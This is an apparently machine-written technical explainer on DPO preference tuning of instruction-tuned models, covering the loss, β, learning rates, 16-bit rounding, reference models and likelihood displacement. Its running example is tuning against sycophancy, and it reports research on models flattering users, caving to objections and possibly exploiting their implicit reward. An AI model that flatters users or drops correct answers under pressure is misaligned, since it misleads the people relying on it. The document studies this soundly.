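# Preference tuning of instruction-tuned language models: learning rates, regularisation and over-correction

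## What preference tuning is and why it is applied to models that already follow instructions

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training. Each training example contains a request, two answers, and a label showing which answer is better. Training on these examples makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers normally apply preference tuning to an instruction-tuned model, which already answers requests in the form of a conversation, and they usually use direct preference optimisation (DPO). They intend the change to be small, so they take very small training steps and measure the change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

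*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes models that affirm their users much more often than other people do, which can leave users overconfident and less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. A developer might, for example, use preference tuning to reduce this flattery. The model may improve or behave just as before, but it may also over-correct and begin to contradict users who are right.

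### From raw text to a conversational model

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, which turns it into an instruction-tuned model. Preference tuning comes next, often followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, documents the whole sequence, with two further phases between pretraining and SFT.

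The preference stage uses much less data than the SFT stage before it. The rerun of the Olmo 3 recipe in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 preference pairs for DPO. The order of the stages can also vary. In the pipeline of *Limite 1B* (2026), DPO comes straight after distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), and SFT and RL then alternate. Some models have no preference stage. The maths and search model in *ZGCM-1* (2026) goes directly from SFT to RL, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning.

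Comparing models trained with and without SFT shows what an instruction-tuned model can already do before preference tuning. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of training the base model Mistral 7B, using GPT-4 to grade the results from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. DPO applied directly to the base model scored 4.76, SFT alone scored 6.64, and SFT followed by DPO scored 7.00. The model without SFT could solve a riddle about overtaking runners, but it had not learned the format of a conversation and, after answering, repeatedly printed the markers that separate speakers instead of stopping. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, adding DPO to SFT raised the win rate only from 85.65% to 86.07%, well within the stated error, so in this short run nearly all of the conversational ability came from SFT.

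Further imitation training does not replace preference tuning. When Tunstall and colleagues ran a second round of SFT on the best-rated answers from the preference data, the MT-Bench score fell to 6.19. SFT provides only answers to copy, whereas a preference pair also provides an answer to avoid, and DPO trains on the difference. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same Olmo 3 checkpoint. DPO made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of that increase. Pairs also have a practical advantage, because judgements about which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

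### The developer's stage and the outsider's adaptation

A developer that runs preference tuning in its own pipeline has the SFT data and every earlier checkpoint. If a round of tuning damages something, the developer can mix old data back in, change the preference pairs and start again, or leave the repair to a later stage. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely finish the process in a single pass and keep revising the preference data, test prompts and safety policies.

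Researchers outside a model's developer start from the released model, which has usually been through preference tuning already, and perhaps RL as well, on data they cannot inspect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were in this position when they tuned Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite-4.1-8B against flattery. Outside researchers cannot replay the original training data to protect old behaviour, and they can find out what earlier rounds instilled only by testing for it. The exception is fully open model families such as Olmo 3, whose data are public, so *WildTrace* (2026) could rerun SFT, DPO and RL separately.

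Most of what follows applies to both situations, but losing old behaviour is a worse problem for the outsider, who has fewer ways to notice or undo it.

### One preference pair and the DPO loss

In one example of a preference pair, a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that is correct. The preferred answer explains that the capital is Canberra, and the rejected answer agrees with the user. A data set meant to reduce flattery should also contain the reverse case, in which the user names Canberra, the preferred answer agrees and the rejected answer wrongly objects. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 training pairs balanced in this way so that the model would not learn to disagree with everyone.

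DPO turns such pairs into a single number, the loss, which training then lowers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, m)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin for a single pair:

$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, the frozen copy. The positive number $\beta$ sets how large a change from the reference model counts as enough. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any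 number to a value between 0 and 1.

A model produces an answer token by token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for anything longer than a few words. The probabilities therefore enter as logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of an answer is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer. The margin $m$ measures how much more the tuned model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does.

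Suppose the reference model gives the correction about Canberra a log-probability of −42 and the flattering answer −35. At the start, the tuned model is identical to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. After some training, the tuned model's log-probabilities are −41 for the correction and −39 for the flattering answer. The correction has gained 1 and the flattering answer has lost 4, so the margin is 5 and, with β at 0.1, the loss is 0.47. The flattering answer is still about seven times as probable as the correction, down from about 1,100 times at the start. A positive margin means that the model has shifted towards the better answer relative to the reference, but it does not guarantee that the model will give that answer.

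Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers using RLHF first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people favour. They then use reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model (the reference model). KL divergence measures how far one model's distribution over answers lies from another's. Developers can estimate it by sampling many answers from the tuned model and averaging how much more log-probability the tuned model gives each answer than the reference model does. It is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. The DPO loss imposes this constraint implicitly through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rather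 than through a separate penalty term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

### What happens in a training run

In each training step, the training program computes the loss on a handful of pairs, called a batch. It then works out which direction to move each weight to lower that loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. The learning rate is the multiplier that sets how far the weights move at each step. Zephyr's preference data covered 64,000 prompts, so one pass through them in batches of 32 pairs takes 2,000 steps.

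Many outsiders use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds almost 17 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 64, the rank used in the DPO run of *OI-Bench* (2026), would add about half a million. Training then needs no separate copy of the reference model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original. Training fewer numbers does not by itself keep the change in behaviour small, because the added matrices act on every answer.

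The source of the answers also matters. On-policy data are answers written by the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the starting model writes both answers and people label them, but they expected practitioners to reuse public data sets, and many do. Zephyr was trained on pairs written by other models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew candidate answers from the model itself. For some of these, they prompted it to take another person's point of view, because a model that nearly always sides with the user would otherwise produce hardly any answers worth preferring.

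### How DPO spread

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most openly available chat models had been tuned only with SFT. DPO removed both the reward model and the RL loop, but it didn't catch on until the autumn. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert attributes the delay to the search for the right data and settings, "specifically, surprisingly low learning rates". Zephyr, which he co-wrote, began DPO's wider adoption in October 2023, and Tülu 2 and other models followed within months.

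Tunstall and colleagues trained at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in DPO, a fortieth as much. The DPO paper had already given a default of 1 × 10⁻⁶ in an appendix, which is only twice their DPO rate. The two teams used different optimisers, the rules that turn the computed direction into a step, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the low rate was probably most surprising to people who were used to the rates in SFT.

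DPO is no longer the newest method, but Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that used it. He regards it as a way to get a solid model, though not the best one, and thinks that most well-staffed laboratories reach higher peak performance with other methods.

### Nudging, retraining, forgetting and over-correction

To tell whether preference tuning against sycophancy has worked, a developer needs at least two measurements of sycophancy and further tests of the model's other behaviour. Blank and colleagues offer a good way to measure sycophancy. They took 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that the model answers correctly, had a simulated user object in eleven different wordings, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3 7B this rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no overt examples of giving in to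 objections. Preference tuning can therefore increase sycophancy as well as reduce it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy also rises when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones.

Blank and colleagues also trained on pairs in which a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one, and then swapped the labels. The rate fell to 0.6%. This alone doesn't show that the problem was fixed, because a model that never revises anything would score 0%.

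A second measurement is therefore needed to detect over-correction, a change in the intended direction that goes past the useful point. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) uses 1,000 cases in which the model had answered wrongly and the user then offered valid information. After SFT (not DPO) on data meant to reduce sycophancy, the models accepted that information in only 27.4% to 46.7% of cases. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) describes the extreme case as a model that has become impossible to persuade. Personal advice has no answer key, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use forum posts on which readers have already given a verdict. They count both the users at fault whom the model excuses and the blameless users whom it criticises.

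The two measurements are related. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares many models and finds that those which defer less to users also tend to revise less when an outside source described as reliable gives them good reason to. Crude methods of reducing flattery may therefore normally cause some over-correction.

Developers hope for nudging, in which the model caves in less often, still accepts valid corrections, and otherwise behaves the same within measurement error. A tester who uses too few questions could miss a considerable change in other behaviour and call the result nudging. For a rate near 30%, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way on 1,000 questions, but about nine on 100.

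Retraining means that a round of preference tuning has also replaced behaviour outside its target. In a small case of this, some of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' models began to reply as if they were a person involved in the user's quarrel, complaining of hurt feelings, and the team needed a further round of preference tuning to remove the behaviour.

Forgetting is the loss of a skill or behaviour that the model had before the tuning round. The term used to refer mainly to lost knowledge. *CapTrack* (2026) widens it to cover a model's default manner and its compliance with required formats, and scores each against the starting model. By that standard, a model has forgotten something if it flatters less but now gets sums wrong, or if it no longer keeps to a format it used to follow. A model whose answers have only grown longer after retraining has not forgotten anything.

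## Theory: what β, the learning rate and the reference model each control

A developer can use β, the learning rate and number of steps, or the choice of reference model to limit how much a round of DPO changes the model. β determines the margin at which training on a pair would settle. The learning rate and number of steps limit how far the weights can move, and the reference model is the point from which DPO measures the margin. On most preference data, no run can reach the margin that β implies, so the main limits on the change are the learning rate and number of steps.

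### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues starts from the RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training looks for the model $\pi$ that makes $J$ as large as possible. Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts in the data and the answers that $\pi$ gives to them. Suppose for the moment that $\pi$ can be any distribution over answers, whether or not a neural network could produce it. The best distribution then has an exact formula:

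$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, we divide the objective by $-\beta$ and collect terms, which turns maximising it into minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

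If the correction about Canberra has a reward one unit higher than the flattering answer, the best model multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the correction rather than the flattering answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For the same difference in reward, a lower β allows a much larger departure from the reference model.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible texts. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

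$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. The probability of the recorded label is then $\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ over the pairs, and minimising it selects the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.

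The gradient of the loss shows what training does to a single pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w - g_l)\big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, the direction in which the weights would move to make that answer more probable, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected answer. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, in the direction that favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the weight of the pair. It equals β/2 at the start, when the margin is zero, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. For a pair on which the model has moved the wrong way it rises, but never above β. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints this factor with the sign inside σ reversed, which would make the push grow as the model learned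 the pair. The main text has it right.)

This fading is important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the fading weight or a reference model. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit.

### The margin at which a pair settles

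If people prefer one answer with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$. The ideal margin is therefore

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a preference that holds 90% of the time, this is ln 9 / β, or about 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01. A nat is the unit of natural log-probability, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7.

The gradient leads to the same result. If ten people label the same pair and nine favour the correction, nine copies of the pair push the margin up, each with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, and one pushes it down with weight $\beta\sigma(\beta m)$. The dissenting label stops the margin from growing beyond the point where these pushes balance, which is $e^{\beta m} = 9$.

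A margin of 22 nats multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion, but the change per token is small when the answers are long. Spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each, this margin requires each token's probability to change by about 6%. At 220 nats, every token of the preferred answer would have to become 73% more probable and every token of the rejected answer 42% less probable. Many tokens in a fluent answer already have a probability above 0.6 and cannot rise by 73%, so other tokens would have to change by more.

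In real runs, the change is spread unevenly across tokens. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared token probabilities before and after DPO on a Mistral 7B model. The probabilities of a small share of the vocabulary had changed greatly, and this share grew as β fell. The most extreme differences reached about −10 nats, which makes a token some 22,000 times less probable on average. The token whose probability fell most was the one that ends an answer, and the models tuned with a lower β generally wrote longer answers. As Liu and colleagues point out, β acts on whole answers and does little to prevent extreme changes in single tokens.

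### When each pair has a single label

Preference data sets usually contain only one label for each pair. The observed preference is then 100%, so $p/(1-p)$ and the ideal margin are both infinite, whatever the value of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one answer always wins, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives the losing answer a probability of exactly zero, even if β is very large. This can happen even when people disagree about which answer is better, because the few labellers who compare them may all agree. If 80% of people favour an answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and with only one labeller the data always look unanimous.

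The problem comes from the scale on which DPO measures preferences. In the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$, going from 99% to 99.89% counts for as much as going from 50% to 90%, and the scale has no upper limit. Ordinary RLHF has the same weakness in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the effect is smaller in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite even though infinite rewards would fit the labels best. The KL penalty then only has to counter finite rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, a point that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats.

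Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

In IPO, τ has the role of β. The target margin is 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01, and the loss pulls the model back if it overshoots. If there are two possible answers, equally probable under the reference model, and people always prefer one of them, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% whatever the value of β.

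Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this with a toy experiment on three possible answers, ranked consistently in the data. After 18,000 steps, DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every τ they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. The experiment shows where DPO ends up if training goes on long enough, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The toy model had three adjustable numbers and a learning rate of 0.01, 20,000 times Zephyr's DPO rate. In a language model, thousands of pairs share the same weights, and similar pairs with opposite labels pull those weights in opposite directions, much as disagreement between labellers does. The average margin may then settle at a finite value even though each pair has only one label.

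In one experiment in the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier chose the preferred answer, so the label for any given pair was always the same. DPO still reached a high reward at a low KL divergence from the reference model. Deterministic labels therefore do not ruin every run, though we cannot tell from this experiment whether β or the finite length of training kept the divergence low.

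Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that β sets the KL distance explicitly and that DPO steps exactly to the corresponding solution. This describes the derivation fairly, but it holds only if no response is preferred to another 100% of the time and the run converges. Even then, β sets how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalised, and the distance moved also depends on how large the rewards are.

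If β does not stop the margin from growing, early stopping can, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention. A low learning rate has much the same effect, since the distance travelled depends on both the number of steps and their size. A theory of DPO as people actually use it would therefore have to describe runs that stop before convergence. Im and Li do this in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, which analyses DPO, IPO and related losses after a finite number of steps. Label smoothing, which treats every label as possibly wrong, can also restore a finite target. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the target is again 22 nats at β = 0.1.

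### Two readings of β

Advice about β can sound contradictory. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a setting for "policy conservativeness", and Liu and colleagues as the strength of the KL constraint, so a larger β should mean less change. Yet β also multiplies the gradient, which suggests that a larger β pushes harder. The weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ shows that each reading is correct at a different stage of training:

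| Margin in nats | Weight at β = 0.1 | Share of its starting value | Weight at β = 0.01 | Share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 100% | 0.0050 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.012 | 24% | 0.0045 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 1.3% | 0.0038 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.000005 | under 0.01% | 0.0027 | 54% |

The gradient weight on a preference pair starts ten times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.01, but it shrinks much sooner as the margin grows. Beyond a margin of about 31 nats, the weight is larger at β = 0.01.

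If each step were simply the learning rate times the gradient, the tenfold difference at the start would matter a great deal, and raising β would be much like raising the learning rate. Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for every weight:

$$\Delta\theta = -\,\eta\,\frac{\bar{g}}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{g}$ a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and $\overline{g^2}$ a running average of their squares. (Adam also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If every gradient becomes ten times as large, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. Two runs at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 therefore begin with almost identical steps. The same holds for RMSprop, the optimiser used in the DPO paper, because it divides by the same kind of average.

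With Adam, β still affects how much each pair counts relative to the others. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 20 nats counts for only 24% as much as a pair the model has not learned yet, so training concentrates on the unlearned pairs. At β = 0.01, the learned pair still counts for 90% as much, and its margin keeps growing alongside the others. A larger β therefore mainly reduces change later in an Adam run, and the conservative reading is the better guide. This fits Liu and colleagues' results, in which one model broke down entirely at the lowest β they tested.

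Even with a large β, the weights keep moving until the learning rate falls or the run ends. When the gradients of all pairs fade together, Adam's average of squared gradients also shrinks after a delay, and the steps return towards their former size. These steps are less useful because the remaining gradients vary more from batch to batch.

Some of the confusion about β comes from notation. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses IPO with a KL penalty weighted by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Before copying a value of β from a paper, it helps to check whether the penalty is weighted by β or 1/β.

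### How far the weights can move

Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight normally moves by no more than about one learning rate per step. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight therefore moves by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.5% of a typical large language model weight of around 0.02. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the limit is 0.005, or 25% of the weight. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate that Tunstall and colleagues used for SFT, the limit is 0.02, so the change could be as large as the weight itself.

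Few weights get near these limits, because that would take a gradient of the same sign at every step. If the signs were random, 1,000 steps would move a weight only about 32 times the learning rate from its starting value. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, that is less than 0.1% of the weight's size. Most schedules also lower the learning rate during the run, and a linear decay to zero halves the limit. The estimate does not apply to LoRA, where the change to a weight matrix is the product of two small matrices, one of which starts at zero.

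A 2.5% change in each weight can shift a unit's output by more than its original size. For example, suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.02 with a random sign. Most of the products cancel, so the sum is typically about 1.3. If training then shifts every weight by 5 × 10⁻⁴ in whichever direction raises the sum for one particular pattern of inputs, the shifts add about 2.0. Shifts in random directions would have added about 0.03.

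Training produces coordinated shifts because the gradient moves each weight in the direction that helps with the current pairs. Real pairs produce many different patterns of input, so the shifts are less coordinated than in this example, but the example still shows why developers need such low learning rates. With ten times the learning rate, the coordinated shift could reach 20, and the unit's old output would have little effect for that pattern of inputs. A low rate makes it possible to change behaviour only slightly, but doesn't guarantee it, because small changes in the weights can still change behaviour a lot.

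### Steps too small for 16-bit storage

Very low learning rates can also fail because rounding erases the updates. To save memory, many training programs hold the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Between about 0.016 and 0.031, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.00012 apart. A step of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is about 1/240 of that gap, so adding it to a weight of 0.02 and rounding to the nearest bfloat16 number gives the old weight back. The same happens at the next step, so 1,000 steps may leave the weight unchanged.

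With rounding, a step changes a weight only if it exceeds half the gap, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a weight of 0.02. Even the SFT rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is too small for that. Smaller weights have smaller gaps, so some of them can still change. If the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, a full step of 5 × 10⁻⁷ can change about 1% of them and a step of 5 × 10⁻⁶ about 8%.

The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit numbers, which are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart near 0.02. The steps then accumulate properly, and the program rounds to 16 bits only for the calculations that need speed. When the developer saves the finished model in 16 bits, a weight that has moved by 5 × 10⁻⁴ stays changed because it has crossed about four bfloat16 gaps, while one that has moved only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ from its bfloat16 starting value rounds back to it.

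A developer without the 32-bit copy may find that the tuned model behaves almost exactly like the original, and wrongly conclude that tuning succeeded in making a small change or that the preference data is weak. Raising the learning rate until the behaviour changes is a poor fix, because rounding would still block updates to most of the weights, while the weights that do change would change by more at each step.

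### What the reference model does

In the DPO gradient, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ appears only inside the margin. It helps determine how soon the update from a pair shrinks, but the update always favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. Once the model has moved away from the reference, only pairs with opposing labels push it back. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to answers the model writes during training, so it grows if the model begins to write something the reference model would hardly ever write. DPO measures the change only on the answers in the preference dataset.

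The reference model is still worth having. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with a version that drops the reference and uses the tuned model's own log-probability as the reward. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own and corrects for length. With the best β for each method, a Mistral 7B model scored 16.25 with the reference and 12.84 without it. Dropping the reference also made the answers about twice as long. This is only one benchmark, but the difference in length suggests that the reference stabilises the result.

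The reference model also limits how much DPO can improve a model, because the worse answer can remain more probable even when the margin is positive, as in the Canberra example. The Mistral model that Liu and colleagues tuned at β = 0.1 had a positive margin on 72% of held-out pairs, but it gave the preferred answer the higher probability on only about half of them.

The result of DPO therefore depends on how confident the reference model is, as well as on which answer it favours. The blog post *Continued musing on DPO* considers two reference models that rank all answers identically, one of which has more extreme probabilities. In the Canberra example, the reference model favours the flattering answer by 7 nats, and a sharper one might favour it by 14. If DPO shifts both by 22 nats towards the correction, using the same labels, the tuned models favour the correction by 15 and 8 nats. The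 post argues that the two results should be roughly the same, and that this requires an extra setting to adjust for the reference model's sharpness.

The reference doesn't have to be the starting model, and Liu and colleagues tried stronger models instead. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the Mistral model's score rose from 16.25 to 20.25, but a Tülu 2 model scored 7.85, below its 8.50 before any preference tuning. Liu and colleagues suspect that the reference and the model being tuned have to be similar, for instance by sharing a base model. An outside reference is also a drawback for someone who wants only a small adjustment, because the margin no longer starts at zero or measures how far the model has moved from its own earlier behaviour. Using the tuned model as the reference for a second round resets all the margins to zero, so they no longer measure how far the model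 has moved from the original.

### Answers and prompts outside the data

Even a perfectly fitted margin does not determine how probable each answer is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a case with three possible answers and preference data on only the first two. Suppose the ideal ratio between those two is 3 to 1. Under both DPO and IPO, a model that gives the three answers probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% fits the data perfectly, and so does one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that both losses control the ratio between two answers but not the probability of each. For a language model, the data cover only a handful of the possible answers to each prompt. Training can satisfy the loss while the preferred answer becomes less probable, and the loss does not determine which other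 answers become more probable.

The theory predicts even less about new prompts. The formula for the best model treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't link a question about Canberra to an arithmetic problem or a poem. In a real network the same weights handle all of them, so tuning against flattery also changes the calculations behind the model's arithmetic. The DPO loss has no term for arithmetic unless the data include it. A developer can't tell from β or the learning rate whether the model's arithmetic will get better or worse, or by how much.

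Rafailov and colleagues left this question open. In a first test, they used models trained to summarise Reddit posts to summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for a model trained with RLHF. But both tasks were summarisation, so the test did not measure any loss of unrelated skills. They also noticed that their dialogue model's win rate dipped slightly late in training and wondered whether it was learning to exploit its own implicit reward.

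## Theory and tests: how training on preference pairs can lower the preferred answer

DPO can make the preferred answer less probable than it was before training, because the loss falls whenever the rejected answer's log-probability drops by more than the preferred answer's. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers that report it. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers gain whatever the two answers in the pair lose, and the harm depends on which answers gain.

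### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can reply only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and is trained on a single preference pair that favours "No" over "Never". If the model stored a separate score for each reply, training would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave that of "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would always become more probable.

A language model scores every possible next token using the same hidden embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. It computes each token's score by multiplying the embedding with that token's own list of numbers, its unembedding. A change in the embedding therefore changes all the scores.

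To keep the arithmetic simple, let each list be a single number, with unembeddings of −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". "No" is 1 higher than "Never", so the margin grows when the embedding increases. But an increase of 1 also lowers the score of "No" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. Starting from probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the replies change as follows:

| Margin in nats | No | Never | Yes | Loss at β = 0.1 |
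|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 12% | 49% | 0.668 |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.644 |

"No" was twice as probable as "Never" and is now more than five times as probable, consistent with the preference label. But the model outputs "Yes" 88% of the time, even though "Yes" does not appear in any pair. Real training also adjusts the unembeddings, which helps "No", so this outcome is possible but not inevitable.

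Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer in real models. They used statements that a model answers with a single token of agreement or disagreement. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one statement. They repeated this with ten statements and averaged the largest drop in each run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" caused an even larger drop, from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front.

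### Pairs with similar embeddings

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

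The first term is the dot product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of $H_w$. The score is zero if the two sums are equal and negative if they are at right angles or point in opposite directions. It is positive if $H_l$ extends further than $H_w$ in the direction of $H_w$, which can happen when the rejected answer is longer. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The derivation treats the embeddings as if training could set them directly, so the prediction needed testing on real networks.

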